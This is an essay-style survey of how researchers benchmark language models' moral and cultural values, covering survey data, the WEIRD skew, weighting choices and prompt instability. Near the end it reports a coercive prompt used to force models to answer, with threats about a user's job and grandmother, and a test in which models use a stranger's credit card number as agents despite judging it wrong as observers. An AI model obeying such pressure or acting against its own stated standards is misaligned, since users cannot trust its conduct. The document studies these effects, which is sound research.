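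| Expressivism | Moral claims mainly express attitudes such as disapproval | The most common attitude | The range of attitudes in the population |

It is tempting to match each position to a benchmark, with realists using gold labels and everyone else using distributions, but this doesn't work.

A realist believes the care-home question may have a correct answer, but needn't believe anyone knows it. A cautious realist could refuse to publish a gold label and test the model's reasons instead. Realism also leaves open whether a chatbot should tell people the truth about a moral question or help them find it for themselves.

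A relativist has to say whose standards count, and the poll doesn't show this, because the 70–30 split could come from two communities with different standards or from a single community that hasn't worked out what its standards imply. Condorcet's theorem applies only if the correct answer is fixed before the vote. If the majority's opinion is itself the standard, the majority can't be mistaken and the theorem doesn't apply. According to the encyclopedia, however, the theorem doesn't require realism, since a moral standard that a society has already constructed could also supply correct answers.

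An expressivist can consistently want a model to condemn cruelty every time, because wanting this is itself an attitude. Someone who disapproves of cruelty can also disapprove of a chatbot that defends it in 5% of its replies. Expressivism seems to favor comparing models with the distribution of human views, since it implies that a model giving an unpopular answer hasn't got a fact wrong, but it doesn't rule out objecting to that answer.

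Two researchers could therefore agree completely about the nature of morality and still want different benchmarks, because they disagree about what the model is for or how it should treat its users.

Some apparent disagreements don't raise these issues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in politics, the problem is often an ambiguous question rather than a missing fact. "Is it acceptable to move the parent?" could mean "Is the family entitled to do it?" or "Is it the best thing for the parent?" If 100 of the 300 people who objected had the second question in mind, those 100 may not disagree with the majority about the first. A clearer question would then change the distribution of answers without changing anyone's moral views.

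### Why a 70% share is not a 70% credence

A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number between 0 and 1. A 70–30 split measures how many people hold each view, and it is easily mistaken for a 70% credence that the majority is right.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all these facts but still doesn't know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She could have this moral uncertainty without ever learning what anyone else thinks.

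Suppose two towns have 1,000 people each. In the first, everyone is 70% confident that the care-home move is acceptable. In the second, 700 people are certain that it is acceptable and 300 are certain that it isn't. The average confidence that it is acceptable is 70% in both towns. But if a pollster makes everyone choose an answer, the first town will presumably vote 1,000 to 0 and the second 700 to 300. The poll would show a split only in the second town, even though everyone there is certain and everyone in the first town is unsure.

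The same split can also justify different beliefs, depending on what an outsider assumes about the voters' reliability. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and the vote is 700 to 300. Under Condorcet's assumptions, with voters who are right 60% of the time, the outsider should be practically certain that the majority is right. In the example with misleading questions, the outsider's credence in the majority's answer should be 80%. If people are as likely to be worse than chance as better, it should be 50%.

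Philosophers who study disagreement have mostly asked how much it should change a person's mind. Christensen starts with two cases. In the first, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so each should become much less confident in their answer. In the second, a listener at a school music contest thinks Kirsten played better than Aksel, but a man insists that Aksel was better, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener needn't change their mind much, because parents tend to overrate their children.

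Christensen concludes that we should judge the people who disagree with us independently of our own reasoning about the disputed question, so we can't dismiss them merely because we think their answer is wrong. If we have strong independent reasons to think them as well informed and as likely to reason correctly as those who agree with us, we should become less confident, and perhaps suspend judgment. Adam Elga, another philosopher, defends a similar "equal weight view". He argues that before thinking about a question, we should estimate how likely we would be to be right if the other person disagreed with us. If they do disagree, we should be only as confident in our answer as that estimate.

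Both rules take into account how reliable the people who disagree are, not just how many there are. A 2012 Gallup poll found that 46% of Americans believed God created humans in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years. Christensen doesn't think this should weaken anyone's belief in evolution, because there is no strong independent reason to consider the people who deny it equally reliable on the subject. But if economists split evenly over whether a higher minimum wage helps the poor, a layperson should become less sure, even if nearly all their friends agree with each other.

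Moral questions are harder than either case because people also disagree about who is reliable. Elga's example is two friends with opposing politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether humans have souls and what rights people have, so each has reason to think the other would probably get abortion wrong too. On Elga's view, they needn't treat each other as equally reliable on this question, however intelligent they both are. People therefore don't have to suspend judgment on everything controversial. But this view also makes it easy to listen only to people who already agree, and Christensen warns that we probably overestimate how strong our independent reasons are for discounting opponents.

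Christensen argues that when philosophers keep disagreeing about questions that have right answers, their methods can't be generally reliable on those questions. This casts doubt on gold labels that come from experts. A panel of ethicists might still provide good labels for cases where ethicists agree. On contested cases, a different panel could produce a different label, and the benchmark wouldn't show this.

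A distribution preserves the warning that disagreement provides, but it leaves out people's reasons for disagreeing. John Stuart Mill, the 19th-century philosopher whose defence of free speech Christensen discusses, valued dissent because hearing objections lets people correct their opinions. The care-home poll records that 300 people objected. Learning from them would require knowing whether they were thinking of a parent's right to decide or of a bad care home nearby.

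Even a genuine 70% credence wouldn't justify giving an answer 70% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues argue that, where moral views allow the comparison, people should weigh how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely it is to be true. Suppose Alice has a credence of 70% that moving her own mother would be slightly better than keeping her at home, worth 1 point, and of 30% that it would be a serious wrong, worth −10. The expected value of moving her is

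0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

Keeping her mother at home is worth 0, so Alice should do that, even though she thinks moving her is probably fine. The numbers are invented, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that some moral theories only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another. But if a model drew its answers in proportion to Alice's credences, she would get the advice to move her mother in 70% of conversations, which is worse than always getting the advice to keep her at home.

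### When majority answers contradict each other

When questions are linked, majority answers can contradict each other, as in the earlier example of the broken promise. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) present the standard legal version, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. All three accept the legal rule that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

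| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant breach it? | Is the rule correct? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts everything needed to hold the defendant liable but finds the defendant not liable. At least one of the four majority answers must be wrong, and the vote doesn't show which.

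The defendant would win if the court voted only on the final question, but would lose if it voted on the contract and the breach and then applied the rule. A benchmark designer has the same choice, so the gold label for "Is the defendant liable?" depends on a procedure that none of the judges chose. The encyclopedia suggests that the better procedure depends on what people are good at. If annotators judge the individual facts well but combine them poorly, it makes sense to derive the final label from their judgments of the facts.

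No voting rule can solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, count everyone equally, treat every question in the same way and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A rule that derives liability from the other answers, for example, fails the third condition because it treats that question differently from the rest.

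Replacing the majority labels with distributions doesn't necessarily help, for the same reason as in the earlier example of euthanasia and abortion. If a model matched the judges' two-to-one splits by drawing each answer separately, about 48% of its sets of answers would contradict the rule. It could match the same splits without ever contradicting itself by picking one judge at random and giving all of that judge's answers.

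## Whose opinions form the standard

The result of the care-home poll depends on which 1,000 adults the polling firm interviews. Nigerians would probably split differently from Danes, and people who already live in care homes might disagree with both. Anyone who scores a model against a human distribution therefore has to choose a reference population. In studies that cover many countries, researchers mostly use respondents from one of two existing survey programmes.

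### The World Values Survey and Pew's surveys

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981. According to its own description, the survey has since reached more than 120 societies, with a new round, or "wave", about every five years. Most language model studies that use the WVS rely on the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers 66 countries and territories.

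In each country, a team interviews a random sample of adults who live in private households, whatever their citizenship. The team aims for a sample as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants and 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as China. At these sizes, sampling error is a minor problem for national estimates. Most interviews are face to face, and the team translates the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population.

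The Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys cover subjects such as politics, religion and technology in many countries. Pew also runs separate surveys on religion, which Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) used in *Mind the Gap* to compare models with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories. For those surveys, Pew randomly chose places within each region of a country and then households within each place. It also published weights that correct for people who didn't respond. Pew interviewed people in local languages but published the questions only in English, so Shankar and colleagues had to pay translators to recreate the local-language versions.

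Both programmes are much better than a sample of Reddit users, but their data has gaps:

- **Old answers.** *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) still relies on answers from 2017 to 2021, because few newer datasets cover as much. An eighth wave began in January 2024.
- **Missing countries.** The seventh wave had no data from India until its final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. It covers only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The lead researcher in each country has to raise the money for the interviews, which probably keeps some poorer countries out. In early 2025 the World Values Survey (2025) was still advertising for lead researchers in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East.
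- **Missing questions.** Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that the gaps were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. These are the places where a researcher would most like to check a model's assumptions.
- **Translation.** Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, had native speakers compare the questionnaires. One English statement is that children suffer when a mother works for pay. In the Vietnamese version, they suffer when she spends *too much time* working. The WVS also has a question close to the care-home example, about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The Mandarin version leaves out "long-term care".

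People may also give the answer they think will sound respectable. The World Values Survey instructs its fieldwork teams not to encourage untruthful or biased answers, but someone who accepts homosexuality may still not want to say so to a stranger, particularly if relatives can hear. In the seventh wave, Canadian and Dutch respondents filled in the questionnaire online. If people are more candid online, some of the apparent difference between these countries and others comes from the survey method.

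Finally, the questions were written for people. Researchers often summarise WVS answers on a "cultural map" based on ten questions, including how happy the respondent is, whether they have signed a petition and how proud they are of their nationality. It is hard to say what a truthful answer to such questions from a language model would be. For this reason, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) left out questions about matters such as life satisfaction and health, and kept 101 others, in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

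### GlobalOpinionQA

Much of the later work follows a study by researchers at Anthropic, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They combined 2,203 Pew questions and 353 WVS questions into a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions called GlobalOpinionQA. They then calculated how similar a model m is to a country c:

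S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ Sim(P_m(q), P_c(q))

Here n is the number of questions, P_m(q) is the model's distribution of answers to question q, taken from its token probabilities, and P_c(q) is the distribution among people surveyed in that country. Sim is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical distributions score 1.

The researchers tested one Anthropic model, which had learned mostly from English text and from feedback given mainly by North Americans. They asked the questions in three ways:

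1. **Plain question.** The model saw the survey question as written. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
2. **Named country.** The prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond. The model's answers then became most similar to that country's.
3. **Translated question.** The model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the team checked the results. This did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asked in Russian, the model still resembled Americans more than Russians.

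A model's answers can be most similar to those of one country and still differ greatly from them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If we assume that everyone else chose democracy and use base-2 logarithms, the model's similarity is 0.55 to Americans, 0.49 to Turks and 0.22 to Russians. A model that gave each answer a probability of 50% would have a similarity of 0.92 to Americans.

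Another question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% when it saw the plain question, and 73.9% when the prompt named Russia. Naming the country turned an underestimate of 30 points into an overestimate of 43. The model also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. It justified its answer by citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which would probably have convinced a user who knew little about Russia.

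### Groups within one country

A national distribution hides differences between the people in that country. To study these differences, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared each model's distribution of answers with those of demographic groups, using a score based on Wasserstein distance. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) summarise the finding in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, writing that the models disproportionately resembled people who are left-leaning, educated and wealthy.

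This changes how we should read results like those of Durmus and colleagues, because a model can be closer to Americans than to anyone else and still represent many Americans badly. For example, a retired farmer in Kansas may find a chatbot's moral opinions nearly as foreign as someone in Cairo does. Moving the model's answers closer to the American average might not help the farmer, because errors about different groups can cancel out in the average.

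### The WEIRD critique

In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about people in general from a narrow and unusual group. They called this group WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. WEIRD people tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority than most other people. Computer scientists also tend to study a narrow group. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) cite a count in which 73% of the papers at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers, focused on Western populations.

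In *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), Henrich and four colleagues later applied the critique to language models, asking which humans AI researchers mean when they say a model performs at a "human" level. They put WVS questions to an OpenAI model 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance from the United States, the model's answers tended to resemble people's less as that distance grew (r = −0.70).

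They also tested the model's thinking style by having it choose the two most closely related items out of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". WEIRD people more often pair hair with beard, because both are in the same category, while others more often pair hair with shampoo, because people use shampoo on hair. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

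The strong correlation with cultural distance doesn't show that Western culture is the cause. The model's resemblance to a nation correlated even more strongly with that nation's score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85), which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Rich countries with many internet users also produce more of the text that models learn from. Atari and colleagues think the training data is the most likely cause, and Kazemi and colleagues found some support for this in 21 pairs of countries and languages. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72% of the variation in how well GPT-4 Turbo reproduced WVS answers, and 44% for the later GPT-4o.

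### Does the skew persist in newer models?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the skew persists when the prompt doesn't name a country, and shrinks considerably when it does.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares eight models with all 66 countries in the seventh wave. Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models and could place ten of them on the cultural map beside 88 countries. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, such as economic security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. Daryani and colleagues used a similar map for 40 countries and four waves. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, used published profiles of social norms in 75 countries instead of a survey. In one of their scenarios, a guest gives a wrapped present to a host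 in Indonesia, where the custom is to open it later.

| Study | Main models tested | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and six others | DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 out of 1 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt | The average score for China rose from 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and ten mostly small open models | All ten models that answered enough questions leaned towards self-expression | Not tested |
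| Daryani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus | Average error of 0.49 to 0.62 map units | Average error of 0.15 to 0.24 map units |
| Arif and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Answers fitted local norms 22 to 26 points more often for English-speaking countries | The gap fell to 7 to 9 points |

Countries in Daryani and colleagues' study are on average 0.40 map units from the centre of the map, so a program that always gave the world average would have an average error of 0.40. All four models' default answers, when the prompt didn't name a country, had a larger average error than that.

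The skew doesn't depend on where the developer is based. The Chinese-made models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map also leaned towards self-expression, and DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, didn't match China especially well. The strength of the lean varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much closer to the middle of the map than GPT-4o. When Daryani and colleagues named a country, Gemini's answers no longer leaned towards self-expression, but the other three models' answers still did slightly. Exact positions are uncertain, because small changes in the tone of a prompt can move a model a long way.

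The results for Asia don't fit the WEIRD label very well. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories that Daryani and colleagues' models placed least accurately. All but Thailand are rich, industrialised, well-educated democracies, and there is plenty of Japanese text on the internet. Iran, which is neither rich nor democratic, had the smallest error. Neither wealth nor the amount of available text seems to explain these results.

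Shankar and colleagues found that how accurately models reflect opinion in Asia also depends on the subject. They compared the token probabilities of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models with Pew's survey results. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but not on religion, and they did particularly badly on the views of religious minorities. In separate tests, the models rated negative statements about Sunni and Shia Muslims as more plausible than positive ones. Asking in the local language or describing the respondent reduced the errors but didn't remove them. An average over all subjects would hide the poor results on religion, which is central to moral opinion in much of Asia.

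Models may also be out of date. For each country whose views had changed noticeably, Daryani and colleagues checked which survey wave a model's answers most resembled when the prompt named the country but no year. On average, that wave was between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. These figures probably exaggerate the delay, because there was no later wave for a model to match, so even random errors would look like a delay. The evidence that models track change poorly is stronger. In the ten countries whose views had moved steadily in one direction, models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

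### Stereotypes when a prompt names a country

Naming the country in the prompt often reduces the mismatch. Tao and colleagues tested this on OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), it brought the later models' answers closer to local views for 71% to 81% of countries.

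A good match doesn't prove that a model knows much about the country, though. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked open models to predict survey answers in 65 countries, then repeated the test with a randomly chosen country in each prompt. One version of Llama 3 scored 0.765 out of 1 with the right country and 0.764 with a random one, so it was evidently making the same general guess about people everywhere. The newer models in Daryani and colleagues' study respond far more to the name of a country, but any study that reports high scores should include this check.

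When models do respond, they may rely on what a country is best known for. Wedgwood and colleagues tested four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 13 countries. The models' answers moved towards human answers mainly on religion, gender roles and work, and much less on democracy and trust in institutions. Most people could guess that Jordanians are more religious than Britons, but fewer would know which group trusts its courts more.

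The wording also mattered. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer reduced its average distance from the human answers by 0.073. Telling it to answer as someone from there reduced the distance by 0.031, and mentioning that the user came from the country reduced it by only 0.007. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, but for Claude it was no better than role-play. A chatbot may therefore be able to predict roughly what people in a country think without drawing on this when it advises someone from there.

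Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared language models' advice with WVS answers from ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from each country on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should move abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of Japan.

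The size of these gaps is less reliable than their order. Each dilemma's benchmark came from a single survey question, such as one on attitudes to divorce for a dilemma about arranged marriage, and a 4 on the advice scale needn't mean the same as a 4 on a rescaled survey answer. The method also ranks Japan as the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States, which suggests that the five survey questions measure something narrower than individualism. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more "cultural sensitivity" always brings a model closer to the views of the people concerned.

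Users can also introduce errors. Arif and colleagues added a false statement about local customs to some prompts, for example that people in Thailand usually criticise each other directly. The share of answers that fitted the real custom fell by 32 to 47 percentage points compared with prompts that named only the country. A user who confidently states a stereotype will therefore often get advice based on it.

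Researchers disagree about whether asking a model in the local language brings its answers closer to local opinion. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, found that ChatGPT included Thanksgiving when asked in Chinese or Arabic to list public holidays, and that its values stayed close to those of English speakers. Wedgwood and colleagues also found almost no benefit from language alone. But in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. That study used the official WVS translations where available and had models state percentages, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues seem to have taken one answer per question. These differences in method may explain part of the conflict, though the gains were modest. For China, switching languages helped about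 as much as naming the country.

### How the weights change the answer

Even perfect surveys would not produce a single distribution of human opinion for the world, because someone has to decide how much each country counts. The question about democracy and the economy shows how much that choice can matter. The table uses approximate current populations and invented shares of users.

| How the researcher weights the countries | United States | Russia | Turkey | Combined share for "a strong economy" |
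|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 58% |
| By population | 60% | 25% | 15% | 53% |
| By number of chatbot users | 80% | 5% | 15% | 44% |

The same survey answers would produce a majority label of "a strong economy" under the first two rules and "a good democracy" under the third. Giving each country one vote would also produce "a good democracy", by two to one, if everyone who didn't choose the economy chose democracy.

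With more countries, the differences can be greater. The seventh WVS wave includes Andorra, with about 80,000 people. If Andorra and China count equally, one Andorran's opinion counts about 17,000 times as much as one Chinese person's. Weighting by population removes this imbalance, but then India and China together make up over a third of the world's opinion, and few small countries affect the result. *Clash of Languages* (2026) weights WVS scores by the number of native speakers of each language in each country. That suits a study of how models behave in different languages, but the standard for English then depends mostly on Americans.

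*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* treats the average human distribution as an ideal goal, on the grounds that no model can match every country at once. This is a reasonable compromise for research, but it is harder to defend as a target for a chatbot, because the average may not match opinion in any country. If 90% of people in one country and 10% in another accept divorce, a model that matches the average of 50% is off by 40 percentage points in both.

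### Choosing the population

There are at least four plausible reference populations for the care-home question, and each has a different justification.

**Everyone in the world.** A developer that offers one model to everybody might say that everybody's opinions should count. This argument seems most convincing for questions that affect people everywhere, such as how much present generations should sacrifice for future ones. It is weaker for the care home question, because the answer depends on pensions, housing and the quality of local care, which differ between countries.

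**The people of one country.** National opinion reflects those local conditions, and citizens already make many decisions together through their laws. But a chatbot often doesn't know where its user lives, and a national majority may treat a minority badly. Shankar and colleagues found that models can misrepresent religious minorities even when they match a country's overall opinion well.

**The people who use the model** receive its advice, so it seems natural to ask them. They are also easy to reach, although they are probably younger and richer than the general population. A more serious problem is that the model's values influence who uses it. If religious users find the advice alien and leave, the remaining users will agree with the model more, and its score will improve even though its answers haven't changed.

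The standard could be based on the opinions of the people a decision affects. On care homes, older people who may have to move and the relatives who look after them seem to have a stronger claim to be heard than a 20-year-old who has never thought about the subject. This principle works well when the affected group is clear, though some of its members, such as people with advanced dementia, may be hard to survey. It works badly when people disagree about who is affected. Much of the dispute about abortion, for example, is about whether the fetus counts as an affected party.

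A researcher can produce a useful score without settling this question. Naming the population and the weights would help, as would checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. If a model looks skewed under all of them, critics can't dismiss the result as a product of the weighting.

### Closeness, fairness and moral merit

A model whose answers are closer to a country's average does not necessarily treat its people more fairly. The average mostly reflects the country's larger groups, so a model could match Nigeria as a whole by reflecting the views of people in its cities but not its villages. Equal distances don't guarantee fairness between countries either. A model can be equally far from two countries when its errors about one are random and its errors about the other all favour the same foreign values. Only people in the second country have reason to complain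 that the model is pushing them in a particular direction.

Being close to human opinion doesn't make a model's opinions morally good, and several of these researchers say so. Wedgwood and colleagues describe their measure as purely descriptive, and Wang and colleagues call survey results a reference and not an absolute standard.

Zhou and colleagues put WVS questions to five models and had three of those models judge whether the answers violated human rights, using the Universal Declaration and regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The models least similar to WEIRD countries, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated those rights. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

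This is fairly weak evidence that cultural variety itself causes the problem. The difference is small, and the automated judging was only 91% accurate when people checked it. The models also differ in much more than culture. BLOOM is older and may have had less training to avoid offensive statements. But the general point doesn't depend on this experiment. One WVS question is whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, and a model shouldn't answer yes more often to users in countries where more people do.

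That argument can't justify the whole Western skew, because most of the questions on which models lean towards Western opinion have little to do with human rights. For example, if a Nigerian user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, human rights charters don't make leaving the better answer.

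## Whether the scores show the values developers intended

Suppose a chatbot scores badly against Nigerian opinion on family duty. Its developer might conclude that training gave the model the wrong values, and train it again. A developer who read a high score as proof of success would be making the same kind of inference. Either conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The model would give much the same answers if the researcher asked in a slightly different way.
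- The answers reflect a general tendency that also appears outside the questionnaire.
- That tendency affects what the model does when it advises people or acts for them.
- The test gives high marks to the tendency the developer wanted.

### How stable the answers are

Trivial changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer to a question about values. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers first gave ten models the statements and options without insisting on a choice. Even the model that chose most often failed to do so for about a quarter of the statements, and four models never chose. In a sample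 of 100 replies that didn't choose an option, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides.

Most earlier studies had got models to answer by telling them that they must choose. Röttger and colleagues did the same, in one version adding that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. They then tried ten wordings of the opening question on two of the models that complied. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14.

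Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in tests of cultural values. They gave five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Some prompts reversed the order of the answer scale, and some had the model reply with a number instead of the option's text, neither of which changes the question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of human answers between 15 countries was 0.114. The formatting changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

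These models are old, but newer studies still find the problem, particularly with the order of the options. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares several kinds of prompt change across four families of open models. Rewording a question left the answers fairly consistent (0.913, where 1 means no change), but reordering the options reduced consistency to 0.407, and to 0.328 on questions about beliefs and values.

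The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, but this can hide the problem. A model that always picked the first option would appear evenly split on every question, and a researcher might report this as ambivalence.

Nguyen and Ahmad offer a way to check whether a question can tell models apart at all. For each model and question, they calculate

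noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. The question about abortion did worst, with a median of 1.38. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of ten questions and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only one. But Claude's rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of 29 alternative instructions about tone and persona. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes were probably a point or two.

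A ratio above 1 is less damaging than it sounds, because it can arise when each model is fairly steady but the models mostly agree with each other. The ratio also describes a single attempt at the question. Averaging over 30 prompts shrinks the error from wording by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30) if the prompts behave like random draws.

Defenders of these tests can also point out that the general direction of a model's answers is more stable than its exact position. In Röttger and colleagues' study, both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado (2024), who found that models' political leanings kept the same direction across different questionnaires. Differences between models may also be stable. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) puts 18 forced-choice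 dilemmas to recent models, 40 times each. Switching from Korean to English changed the models' profiles, but in both languages Claude Opus committed to one side less consistently than the smaller Claude Haiku (0.82 against 0.98 in English).

Exact positions are much less reliable. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), individual answers to the Political Compass Test mostly stayed the same after rewording, with agreement of 0.92 to 0.94. Yet the economic scores of four models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points on an axis that runs from −10 to 10. Evidently, a few small changes can add up when they go in the same direction. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a model leans left, but usually not that it is 1.5 points to the left of another model.

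### From the questionnaire to a general tendency

A stable answer could still be a product of the format. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with a widely reported finding by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In that study, the model had to choose which of two groups to save and couldn't call them equal. When Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others, but it chose the neutral midpoint every time once they added one.

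The ranking could still matter. If an agent ever had to divide scarce medicine between two countries, a slight leaning could decide who got it. But taken together, the two versions of the test support only the claim that GPT-4o leans slightly when it can't call two lives equal, which is much weaker than the claim that it values some nationalities more.

Models can also express different opinions when they write freely than when they choose from fixed answers. Röttger and colleagues asked their two most compliant models to take a clear stance in a blog post, an opinion piece or a similar format. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its own words, and Mistral did the same with 23. The reverse never happened. This suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encouraged agreement. If so, a researcher who used only that format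 would have credited the models with opinions they seldom expressed when writing freely.

The evidence on whether question format changes models' answers is mixed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study by Moore and colleagues that found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It also cites one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers looked close to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. The studies used different models and questions, so both may be right.

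Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which name the setting of the test. For example, a researcher might report that a model usually opposes gun control when it writes opinion pieces, without claiming that the model is conservative. This seems to me a good rule for reporting scores, but it gives developers less than they probably wanted, since nobody can test every setting in which people will use a chatbot.

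### Stated values and conduct

People often fail to act on the moral opinions they give in surveys. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that what people say about eating meat correlates only weakly with what they eat. It also describes a study in which people's answers to hypothetical problems matched their behaviour less closely when the description gave less context. Language models may have the same gap, and several recent studies have looked for it.

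*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a direct test. A model first judges, as an observer, which of several lettered options is right. In a separate conversation, it faces the same options as the agent who has to act. For example, it might say that an assistant shouldn't use a credit card number from a stranger's email, then use the number when it is the assistant. If the two answers differ, the model has contradicted its own standard, so the researcher needs no answer key. According to the paper, whether models act on their judgments depends on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

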